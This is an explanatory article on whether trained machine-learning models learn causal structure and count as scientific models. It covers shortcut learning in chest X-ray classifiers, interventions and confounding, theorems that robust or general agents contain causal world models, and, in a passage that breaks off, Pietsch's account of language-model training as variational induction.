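# Machine learning models and scientific models: causal learning and the limits of the analogy with science

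## Trained models, scientific models and causal features

Machine learning is a family of methods for fitting mathematical functions to data, so that a computer can predict one quantity from others. Scientists use it to forecast rainfall, predict how proteins fold and sort galaxies. In the most common setup, the only feedback during training is how far the predictions are from the recorded answers, and nobody specifies which quantities influence which others. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system that predicts well enough, in enough different circumstances, must have learned this causal information anyway. They also disagree about whether the result of training is a model in the same sense as a physicist's or an epidemiologist's.

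### What a trained model is

A trained model is the input–output function that results when a learning algorithm has fixed a network's adjustable numbers on data. Neupert, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Lecture Notes*, a machine-learning course for science students, write out the function for a network with one hidden layer:

F(x) = g₂(W₂ g₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

The formula reads from the inside out. The input x is a list of numbers, for instance the gray values of the pixels in an X-ray. Each neuron in the hidden layer multiplies every input by a separate weight from the matrix W₁, adds up the products and adds a constant from b₁. The function g₁ then applies a nonlinear change to the result, often by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the two layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The output layer does the same with the hidden neurons' values and produces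 the prediction, such as a probability of pneumonia.

The weights and constants together are the parameters, θ. For an image 224 pixels square and a hidden layer of 100 neurons, W₁ alone has about five million entries. Having so many parameters makes the function flexible. With enough neurons, a function of this form can approximate any smooth function as closely as one likes.

Training chooses the parameters. It needs m examples, each an input xᵢ with its known answer yᵢ, and a loss function that measures how wrong the network is on them. A common choice is the mean squared error:

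L(θ) = (1/2m) Σ ‖F_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it: θ → θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the loss is usually low, though rarely the lowest possible. The procedure uses only the size of the errors and makes no reference to causes.

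A model can have a low loss on its training examples and still predict new ones badly, which is called overfitting. A polynomial of degree 9, for instance, can pass exactly through ten data points whatever process produced them, but it will usually do badly on the eleventh. The standard protection is to split the data at random, for example 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings such as the size of the network, and 15% for a test that plays no part in those choices. Because the split is random, the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The test can therefore show that a network has memorized its examples, but not that it relies on a pattern that holds throughout the dataset and fails outside it.

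As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training data just as well, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location rather than one of these other rules because of its inductive bias, meaning a learner's tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another.

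### What scientists use models for

In science a model stands for a target, the part of the world that scientists use the model to learn about. How models represent, and how people learn from them, are among the main questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*. Neupert and colleagues warn their students that the word changes its meaning between the two fields. A scientific model, such as the Bohr atom or the ideal gas, is a simplified conceptual representation of some phenomenon, whereas in machine learning the word usually refers to a flexible function that approximates a probability distribution. (Some researchers also treat networks as crude models of brains, or learning algorithms as models of human learning, but those uses are a separate matter.)

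The damped oscillator is a good specimen of the scientific kind:

d²X/dt² + 2γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0

For a weight oscillating on a spring, X is the distance from the resting position and t is time. ω is the frequency at which the weight would oscillate without friction, and its square equals the spring's stiffness divided by the mass. γ measures the friction. When friction is weak, the solution is a wave whose height shrinks over time and is proportional to e^(−γt).

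A physicist can use this equation to predict where the weight will be in a minute, and to explain why the motion dies out, by pointing to the friction term. She can also infer something about the target that she has not measured directly. For example, if the height of the swings halves every ten seconds, γ is ln 2 divided by 10, or about 0.07 per second. She can also work out what a stiffer spring would do, or the same spring in oil, without building either. The same equation fits other things, such as the rise and fall of a chemical concentration, but then every symbol takes on a new meaning.

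Now suppose she trains the one-hidden-layer network on measured pairs of t and X. It may match the curve as closely as she likes over the period she measured. The input means time and the output means distance because she set it up that way. But nobody has assigned a meaning to the individual weights, and she doesn't know which ones to change to get the curve for the spring in oil. People disagree about how much this matters. One could think that the weights have no meaning, or that they have one that takes work to recover.

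### Causes, effects and shortcuts

A predictor can use any input associated with the quantity it predicts, whatever the reason for the association. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, by Nastl and Hardt, sorts the inputs for predicting whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis. Education and past smoking influence the risk of diabetes, so they are causes, or causal features. High blood pressure and heart disease are classed as effects, because diabetes makes both more likely. Obesity is harder to classify because it promotes diabetes but can also result from insulin therapy, which can add weight. Nastl and Hardt put such inputs in a class they call "arguably causal".

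Models very commonly predict a cause from its effect. A shadow on a chest X-ray, for example, is an effect of the disease. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image from which the network has to recover the 7. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) offers a test for the causal direction, which is whether editing the image before the label was assigned could have changed the label. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. If the label is a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", based on looking at the image, the edit might well change it, so the image causes the label.

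A shortcut is an input pattern that predicts well in the training data but has no stable connection to the predicted quantity. In the textbook example, a network trained mostly on images of cows in pastures may rely on grass to identify cows and fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

An invented example shows why training favors shortcuts. Suppose half the patients in a hospital's dataset have pneumonia. The emergency ward puts a metal marker on its X-rays, and because the sickest patients go there, the presence or absence of the marker matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. In other hospitals it matches 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis 80% of the time in every hospital.

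A network that could use only the marker or the shadow would do best with the marker, making 10 errors per hundred patients instead of 20. Giving it both signals leaves its yes-or-no answers unchanged. If the signals err independently, the odds of pneumonia in a patient with the marker but no shadow are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.18 to 0.08. "Pneumonia" is therefore still the better guess, and the network follows the marker whenever the two disagree. It scores 90% both in training and on the held-out test, but only 50% in the next hospital, where the shadow alone would have given 80%.

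More varied data would change this. If a share p of the training images comes from the first hospital and the rest from elsewhere, the marker is right in 0.5 + 0.4p of all cases. When p is below three quarters, that is less than 80%, and the best policy is to follow the shadow, provided that nothing else in the image reveals which hospital it came from.

Real medical images can reveal which hospital they came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. They scored pneumonia predictions by the chance that a random patient with pneumonia ranks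 above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone scores 0.861. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

The Indiana figure is shaky, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia and hospitals differ in more than how many sick people they see. Zech and colleagues got a more telling result by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two home hospitals. Performance held up in Indiana when the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. When the rates differed tenfold, the model scored higher on images from the home hospitals but not on those from Indiana. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts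 over signal* reports a similar failure for COVID-19, where predictive performance fell by half on images from new hospital systems.

Whether an input is a shortcut is a separate question from whether it is causally related to the predicted quantity. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) counts the drain among the known shortcuts. The drain is an effect of the disease, by way of the treatment, but it doesn't help to diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet, and they are the ones who need the diagnosis. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that inputs which are not causes can keep a steady relation to the predicted quantity from one setting to the next, in which case using them improves the predictions. Evidence that an input is not a cause therefore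 doesn't establish that it is a shortcut.

### Shifts, interventions and causal models

The move from one hospital to another is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shifts take many forms. In one example from Castro and colleagues, a network trained on sharp images from a research scanner is then used on images from an ordinary clinical scanner. In another, the study population is older than the patients who come later.

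A change in how common the disease is can make predictions less reliable even when they rely on the shadow that pneumonia causes in the example. When half of all patients are sick, a patient with a shadow has an 80% chance of pneumonia. When one in ten is sick, the chance is 0.08 out of 0.08 + 0.18, or 31%. The chance changes even though the disease produces shadows in the same way as before. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* makes the general point that P(effect given cause) can stay fixed while P(cause given effect) changes with the frequency of the cause. Much of the hope for causal features comes from the same idea, that if the process by which causes produce outcomes stays the same, predictions from causes to outcomes should remain accurate when other things change.

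An intervention is a change that someone makes to a variable from outside, written do(X = x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat on the flame. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If a cook sees a low flame on a working grill, she can conclude that the gas is low. She can't conclude this if she set the flame to low herself by some means that bypasses the gas, because the gas is still on high. The meat will still be rare. In the causal graph, her action removes the arrows that lead into the flame and keeps the ones that lead out of it.

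A causal model combines a graph of which variables influence which with probabilities, and one can use it to compute the result of any such intervention. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the standard version, in which the probability of a whole state of affairs is a product of one factor per variable: the probability of that variable given its direct causes. To compute the result of do(X = x), one deletes the factor for X and sets X to x in the remaining factors, which otherwise stay the same.

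*Causality*, by Hardt and Recht, describes an imaginary population in which half the people exercise, and none of those who do are overweight or have heart disease. Among the rest, one in three is overweight and one in three has heart disease, independently of each other, so one person in six has heart disease overall. Anyone who is overweight must be a non-exerciser, so P(heart disease | overweight) is 1/3. If everyone were made overweight, half would still exercise and be protected from heart disease, so P(heart disease | do(overweight)) is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Weight would therefore help an insurer predict who will fall ill, but a doctor in this population who prescribed weight loss would not reduce heart disease.

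The two probabilities differ because exercise is a common cause of both variables. This is called confounding, and it has misled doctors. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019) recall in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* that a generation of researchers and clinicians believed hormone therapy after menopause lowered the risk of heart disease. Hardt and Recht report that the apparent benefit disappeared once researchers identified socioeconomic status as a confounder.

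More observational data does not always help identify the correct causal graph. Suppose that X, Y and Z are all correlated, but that X gives no further information about Z once Y is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three graphs that fit: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, and X ← Y → Z. They imply different effects of changing Y. Knowing the order in time can determine which graph is correct, and so can certain assumptions about the form of the equations. Without such knowledge or assumptions, graphs that imply the same probabilities predict equally well on any dataset collected without intervention, so a loss function cannot distinguish between them.

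"Learning causal features" can mean two things. One is using only the causes of the predicted quantity as inputs, which Nastl and Hardt tested. The other is learning the whole structure of causes and effects, which is what Richens and Everitt mean. A network that predicts diabetes from high blood pressure uses an effect as an input, so it isn't learning causal features in the first sense. It could still have learned the causal structure correctly, since someone who knows that structure can use effects as clues. Poor results for causes-only prediction are therefore no evidence against Richens and Everitt's claim about causal structure, but people who argue about "causal learning" sometimes confuse the two meanings.

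Two separate questions remain. The first is whether prediction leads to causal knowledge. In *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, Broadbent and Grote (2022) ask the converse for public health, whether anyone needs causal knowledge to predict what an intervention will do. The second is whether a trained model is a scientific model, something from which people can learn about a target as the physicist learns about her spring. A network might have the right causal graph hidden in its weights and still not help anyone understand the disease, whereas people have long learned about real gases from the ideal gas model, which leaves out most of the detail.

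## The case that prediction across many settings requires a causal model

An early version of this idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem is much weaker than the claim it is often cited to prove, that successful control requires a model. Conant and Ashby showed that, under several strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, and they counted this pattern of responses as the model. The response could be the same in every state, so a heater switch fixed at "off" would count as a model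 of the room if leaving the heater off were the best policy at every temperature.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that keeps doing well when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training. They describe the result as a more precise, causal version of the good-regulator theorem. Earlier theory had established which causal knowledge an agent needs to transfer what it learned to a new setting, but only for agents whose assumptions are all causal. Neural networks have many other inductive biases, so it remained possible that one of those would let them transfer without that causal knowledge.

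### Decisions, shifts and regret

The theorems are about decision tasks. An environment consists of variables that influence one another. The agent observes some of them, makes a decision, and receives a utility, which is a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Prediction is a decision task in which the decision is a guess, and the utility might be 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision based on what the agent observes. The agent's regret, δ, is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. In the invented pneumonia example, the network that relied on the metal marker had a regret of 0.3 in the next hospital, because it was right 50% of the time and the best possible policy would have been right 80% of the time.

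Richens and Everitt treat distribution shifts as local interventions, which replace each value of a variable with another value regardless of the rest of the environment. A local intervention could set the variable to a constant, as in do(X = 0), move every object in an image ten pixels to the left, or turn every yes into a no. This restriction keeps assumptions about the causal graph out of the premise. An intervention that made Y depend on X, for example, would be impossible in a world where Y causes X, because it would create a loop.

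The agent also has to handle mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Adding random noise to a measurement, for example, is a mixture of many small displacements. Interventions can force the environment into any single state, so mixtures of them can produce any probability distribution over its variables. The framework still leaves out some shifts, such as the appearance of a new variable or a change in how cases are selected for the data.

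The proofs need more assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that matter for the score. Classifying X-rays meets this condition because a label doesn't change the lungs, but driving a car does not meet it. No single policy can be best in every environment, because an agent with such a policy could do well everywhere without knowing anything about the environment. The agent must also receive a description of each shift before it decides, for instance that X is now fixed at 0.

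Lastly, the theorems hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that if someone drew the probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. One exception is an environment where the utility is D + Y, D is the decision, Y is noise that averages zero, and X affects only how widely Y varies. X then never changes the average utility, so we can't learn anything about X from the agent's decisions.

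### What the theorems establish

Theorem 1 covers agents that are optimal under every mixture of local interventions. Someone who knows such an agent's policy for each mixture, the list of variables and the utility function can work out the exact causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility. This includes variables the agent never observes, which is surprising because the policies describe only a single decision.

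In Theorem 2, the agent's regret can be as high as δ under each shift. One can then recover an approximate causal model, in which each probability is off by at most γ(δ). This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal influences may be missing from the recovered graph.

Theorem 3 proves the converse. With an exact causal model, an agent can compute the optimal policy under any of these shifts, and with a slightly wrong model, it can compute a policy whose regret grows in proportion to the model's errors. Researchers already knew the result for exact models. The new result is that robust agents must have the causal information, not just benefit from it.

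The same causal model yields good policies for any other utility that depends on these variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective sometimes produces general competence. They add that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee learning one, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify it.

### An example with two variables

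The probabilities in the following example come from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. X and Y are each 0 or 1. P(X = 1) is 0.5, P(Y = 1 given X = 1) is 0.9, and P(Y = 1 given X = 0) is 0.3. The agent sees X, guesses Y, and scores 1 if it is right.

If X causes Y, the environment flips a fair coin to set X to 1 or 0, then sets Y to 1 with probability 0.9 if X is 1 and 0.3 if X is 0. If Y causes X, the environment sets Y to 1 with probability 0.6, then sets X to 1 with probability 0.75 if Y is 1 and 0.125 if Y is 0. The two environments produce the same distribution of data, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. In either case, X and Y are both 1 45% of the time and both 0 35% of the time, so the best policy is to guess that Y equals X, which is right 80% of the time.

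Now someone applies do(X = 0) and tells the agent. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 is now 0.3, so the best guess is 0, which is right 70% of the time. If Y causes X, setting X doesn't affect Y, so the probability that Y is 1 is still 0.6 and the best guess is 1. An agent that acts as if Y causes X when X actually causes Y will guess 1 and be right 30% of the time instead of 70%. The opposite mistake lowers accuracy less, from 60% to 40%.

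So good behavior under the shift depends on the direction of the arrow. Behavior can also reveal the numbers. Hide X from the agent, apply do(X = 0) with probability q, and apply do(Y = 1) otherwise. The agent knows q. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 is

0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

This is above one half when q is below 5/7, so an optimal agent guesses 1 below that value and 0 above it. An observer who doesn't know the 0.3 can call it p and infer it from the value of q at which the agent switches. At that value both guesses are equally good, so qp + (1 − q) = 1/2, which gives p = 1 − 1/(2q). Substituting q = 5/7 gives p = 0.3. If Y causes X, the probability that Y is 1 is 1 − 0.4q, which never falls below 0.6, so the agent never switches.

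The observer can get the other numbers by changing the mixture:

| With probability q | Otherwise | If X causes Y, the guess switches at | If Y causes X, the guess switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | do(Y = 1) | 5/7, which gives P(Y = 1) = 0.3 | never |
| do(X = 0) | do(Y = 0) | never | 5/6, which gives P(Y = 1) = 0.6 |
| do(X = 1) | do(Y = 0) | 5/9, which gives P(Y = 1) = 0.9 | 5/6, which gives P(Y = 1) = 0.6 |

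In the world where X causes Y, setting X to 0 or to 1 leads to different values, 0.3 and 0.9, so there must be an arrow from X to Y. In the other world, both settings lead to 0.6, so there is no such arrow. To find out how Y influences X there, the observer has to let the agent see X again. For example, she can apply do(Y = 0) with probability q, otherwise set both variables to 1, and record the agent's guess when it sees X = 1. The guess switches at q = 8/9, so (1 − q)/q gives 0.125, the probability that X = 1 under do(Y = 0).

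An imperfect agent makes the observer's estimates less precise. In the first mixture, when X causes Y, guessing 0 beats guessing 1 by 1.4q − 1. An agent whose regret is at most 0.05 can therefore guess wrongly only when q is between about 0.68 and 0.75, which puts the observer's estimate of p between 0.26 and 0.33. If the allowed regret is 0.4, the agent may keep guessing 1 all the way to q = 1. It then behaves just like an agent in the world where Y causes X, so the observer learns nothing about the direction of causation.

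The general proof repeats this for one variable at a time, starting with those that directly affect the utility and working backward along the arrows. Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables. They recovered graphs and probabilities from policies with varying amounts of regret, and compared the average errors with those of random guessing. The experiment shows how the method behaves in very small environments where its assumptions hold, but it isn't evidence about what networks learn from images or text.

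### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

The 2024 theorems apply to agents that are robust to changes in their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues asked whether an agent that stays in one environment, but can achieve many different goals there, must also have a model of that environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could therefore behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Agents that learned without an explicit model have since mastered a wide range of tasks, which seems to support his view.

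In this setting the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. Each action leads from a state s to the next state s′ with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability for that goal.

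From the policy of such an agent, Richens and colleagues show, one can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.3, a flawless agent with goals of depth 101 estimates it to within 0.065. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the possible success rate needs goals of depth 1,001 for the same precision. So even a very unreliable agent must have accurate information about its world if its goals are deep enough.

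The proof again works by finding a switching point. Suppose an action leads to s′ with a probability of 0.3. The agent must choose, with its first move, between the goal of reaching s′ at most k times in ten tries and the goal of reaching it more than k times. The probability of reaching s′ at most twice is 38%, and the probability of reaching it at most three times is 65%. A good agent therefore picks "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 3. An observer can infer from this switch that the action's probability of leading to s′ is near 0.3. More tries give a finer estimate.

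This requirement does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal for such goals gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities, because the agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work. A network that sorts X-rays also makes one-step decisions, so the case that it has causal knowledge has to rest on the 2024 theorems, and therefore on its robustness to shifts.

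Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data could handle longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, consistent with the theorem. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so none met the theorem's condition, but low average regret was still enough to recover the model.

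Coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within the same time step. To plan for any goal, the agent needs to know only how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. Those probabilities are almost always compatible with either variable influencing the other. The agent would need to know the direction of influence only if someone intervened on X or Y, as in the two-variable example.

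### Actions with consequences, hidden states and memory

Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, notes that few real tasks satisfy the assumption that decisions don't affect the environment. Ceriscioli's standard example is a controller that decides whether to run a lawn sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it scores well if the grass is wet and it hasn't wasted water. Its decision affects whether the grass is wet, so the 2024 theorems don't apply. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must also have learned the causal model in tasks like this one. They identify conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to recover the full model and to derive optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

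The extension requires further assumptions. In the workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer already knows the variables around the decision, the causal arrows between them, and how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly. They also assume optimal policies, with no allowance for regret. The method extends to sequences of decisions in which part of the state is hidden, provided that the causal relations don't change over time. If they do, an observer can draw the wrong conclusion. For example, someone who studied a farm's irrigation on two days in the rainy season would conclude that it has no effect on soil moisture, because the soil was already soaked.

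Hidden states also complicate the theorem about goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that make random choices. Randomness can help when information is missing. For example, if two rooms look the same but have different exits, an agent without memory that always takes the same action will get stuck in one of them, while an agent that tries exits at random will get out. For random agents, Cifuentes must require a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a fair coin between two goals always gets at least half the best success rate, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

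For deterministic agents that do see the state, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal gives the agent one choice, such as between succeeding once and failing a given number of times in a row. If the chance of success is 0.3, a good agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (probability 0.24). These two choices alone place the unknown chance of success between 0.28 and 0.32.

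*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends the other half of the argument, that a causal model is sufficient. (A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) An agent with a causal model can plan under a shift it hasn't been told about by tracking the probability of each combination of hidden state and shift. This calculation preserves the mathematical structure that ordinary POMDP planning methods depend on.

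In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must hold in memory if nobody tells it about the shift. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that state in each. This result shows only that the memories differ, but a second theorem adds the condition that the memory is good enough to predict how valuable each action would be for a family of test goals. Under that condition, an observer can approximately decode from the memory what each action would lead to next.

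To test this, Yamin and colleagues built a small grid world in which a corridor ends at a fork, with one goal up and one goal down. In one version of the world, the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent has to find out which version it is in by trying the controls. Any agent that commits to a direction succeeds half the time. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, because it often failed to commit to a direction before time ran out. One that saw its last three steps and actions reached 88%, and two agents with recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, reached 75% and 78%. An agent told which version it was in always succeeded.

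Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify which version of the world the agents were in from their internal states at the fork. On the first arrival it did no better than chance, as expected, because the agents had no evidence yet. On later visits it was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory, and 50% of the time for the one without. They also trained a decoder to predict the next position at the fork from the internal state and the action. For one recurrent network, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always predicting the most common outcome. For the agent without memory, the decoder gave no improvement.

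### How much the premise demands

In the two-variable example, an agent with the right causal arrow and an agent with the wrong one both score 80% on a held-out test of any length, because the test contains no shift. High accuracy on held-out data is therefore no reason to think that the theorems apply to a network. The physicist's network that matched the motion of one spring doesn't meet the theorems' premise either. It would have to be right about springs of every stiffness in every liquid, when told the stiffness and the liquid.

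Training on data from one setting can't by itself produce an agent that meets the premise. Richens and Everitt point out that low regret in both worlds of the example requires knowing which way the causal arrow points, so learning to cope with the shifts includes a hidden problem of causal discovery, which observations of X and Y can't solve without extra assumptions. Unlabeled data from other settings might help, because if an intervention on Y changes how often X is 1, then Y influences X.

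Defenders can reply that the theorems apply only to systems that predict well across many settings, and that people want such systems. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. Patients expect her to judge their risks well from the first day, without experimenting on them. To do so, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms, and a medical AI would need the same knowledge to match her. On this view, the network that fails in the next hospital is not a counterexample, because the theorems imply that a system without the causal information will fail somewhere.

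Defenders of the argument can also say that its premise is stronger than necessary. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The proof of the theorem about goals uses only n of the many possible goals of depth n. The experiment also still worked with agents that did not meet the theorem's stated condition.

This seems right, but the theorems imply only that an agent without the causal information will have high regret under at least one mixture of interventions. They don't identify the mixture, and it may never occur in practice. A hospital network might only ever face a few dozen kinds of shift, and a predictor that relies on stable effects of the disease could do well under all of them. Researchers don't yet know how much causal knowledge a realistic set of shifts requires, but they have approached the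 question by testing on real datasets whether causal features predict better in new settings.

A related problem is that the result assumes someone describes each shift to the agent. Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption only makes their result stronger. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it too must have the causal information. The logic is sound, but there may be no agents that cope with unannounced shifts. In the two-variable example with X hidden, an agent that doesn't know q has to make the same guess, or randomize with the same probabilities, for every q, so it can't avoid large regret at one end of q's range or the other. An agent that can gather evidence over time can do better, and Yamin and colleagues analyze this case.

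### Recoverable models and stored models

An agent for the mixture of do(X = 0) and do(Y = 1) could consist of the single rule "guess 1 if q is below 5/7, and otherwise guess 0". This agent is optimal for every q, but its rule contains neither the number 0.3 nor an arrow from X to Y. The observer has to calculate 0.3 from 5/7, using the formula and her knowledge of the utility. A more general agent would need more rules, which together would determine the whole causal model, but it's not clear that an agent with those rules would have that model.

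Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anything one could compute from the model, one could also compute from the policy. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model, for instance to plan, or what the agent can be said to know. So the defenders concede that a model can be recoverable from the policy without being stored as a separate part of the agent.

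They don't concede that the result is therefore empty. Conant and Ashby put the model in themselves when they called a fixed response a model. Here, the recovery algorithm for agents with goals is the same for every agent and every environment, and its only input is the policy. If it gives 0.3 in one world and 0.6 in another, the difference must have come from the agent, which must have acquired that information somehow. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning to achieve long-term goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, in whatever form the agent holds it. Brooks's proposal therefore fails if it was meant as a way around that difficulty.

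Still, the model can take a form far from what most people imagine when they hear "world model". In Cifuentes's proof for hidden states, an agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by choosing one of the two alternatives with its first move and then wandering at random, so only the first move uses its information about the world. This works even if every state looks the same to the agent, which can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and attributes it to the theorem's defining goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

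Recovery may also take too long in practice. In the worst case, the running time of the algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 30 yes-or-no variables, the largest exponential factor is about a billion billion, and a small X-ray image has about 50,000 pixels. Ceriscioli's proposed next steps include algorithms that work at a realistic scale and methods for finding out what an imperfect agent believes about causes, as opposed to what is true of its environment.

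Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out what it has stored. Many train a second model to read features of the world from a network's internal activity. Sometimes they also alter that activity and check whether the behavior changes to match. Richens and colleagues point out that this can succeed where their own method fails, for example with an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly. They also see a risk of circularity, because requiring the behavior to adapt correctly to every alteration comes close to assuming low regret under interventions, which already implies a causal model under the 2024 theorems.

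Yamin and colleagues come closest to connecting the two kinds of evidence, because their theorems are about the memory itself. If the correct action depends on a fact that the agent can't currently see, the agent can get that fact only from its memory, so the memory must contain some trace of it. In the grid world, though, the memory only needed to record whether the controls were swapped. They trained the decoder separately on 800 recorded episodes, and it could have learned from those episodes what "up" does in each version of the world.

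## The case that training works like scientific induction

Richens and Everitt's theorems concern what a robust agent must have learned, but not how it could have learned it. Gradient descent only reduces errors, so it isn't obvious how a network trained this way could learn about causes. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch proposed an answer for neural networks in 2021, and his *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) extends it to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. These models continue text so well that they seem to have a world model, meaning a description of a domain's underlying states and how they change. Standard theories describe causal inference as drawing causal graphs and calculating the effects of interventions, but language models do neither. Pietsch argues that their training follows a much older method, which he calls variational induction.

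### Learning from differences

In textbook induction, confidence in a generalization grows with the number of cases that fit it, so each further black raven adds some support to the claim that all ravens are black. Variational induction relies instead on how an outcome changes when circumstances change. Its main rule is the method of difference, best known from the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and the outcome occurs only where that circumstance is present, the circumstance is relevant to the outcome. If the circumstance changes and the outcome stays the same, the circumstance is irrelevant.

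People use this method to find out which switch works which lamp in an unfamiliar room, flipping one switch at a time and seeing which lamp responds. The method fails if somebody else is flipping switches at the same time, so it requires that nothing else that might matter changes between the two cases. Pietsch calls this requirement the homogeneity condition. A randomized drug trial meets it on average, by comparing two groups that differ systematically only in whether they get the drug.

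For a language model, the circumstances are the words so far, each with its position, and the outcome is the next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can also be parts of words or punctuation marks.) During training, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability without access to the next word. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next.

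Pietsch's example is the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", with the last word hidden. Changing "German" to "French" changes the hidden word to "chien", while changing "word" to "token" leaves it as "Hund".

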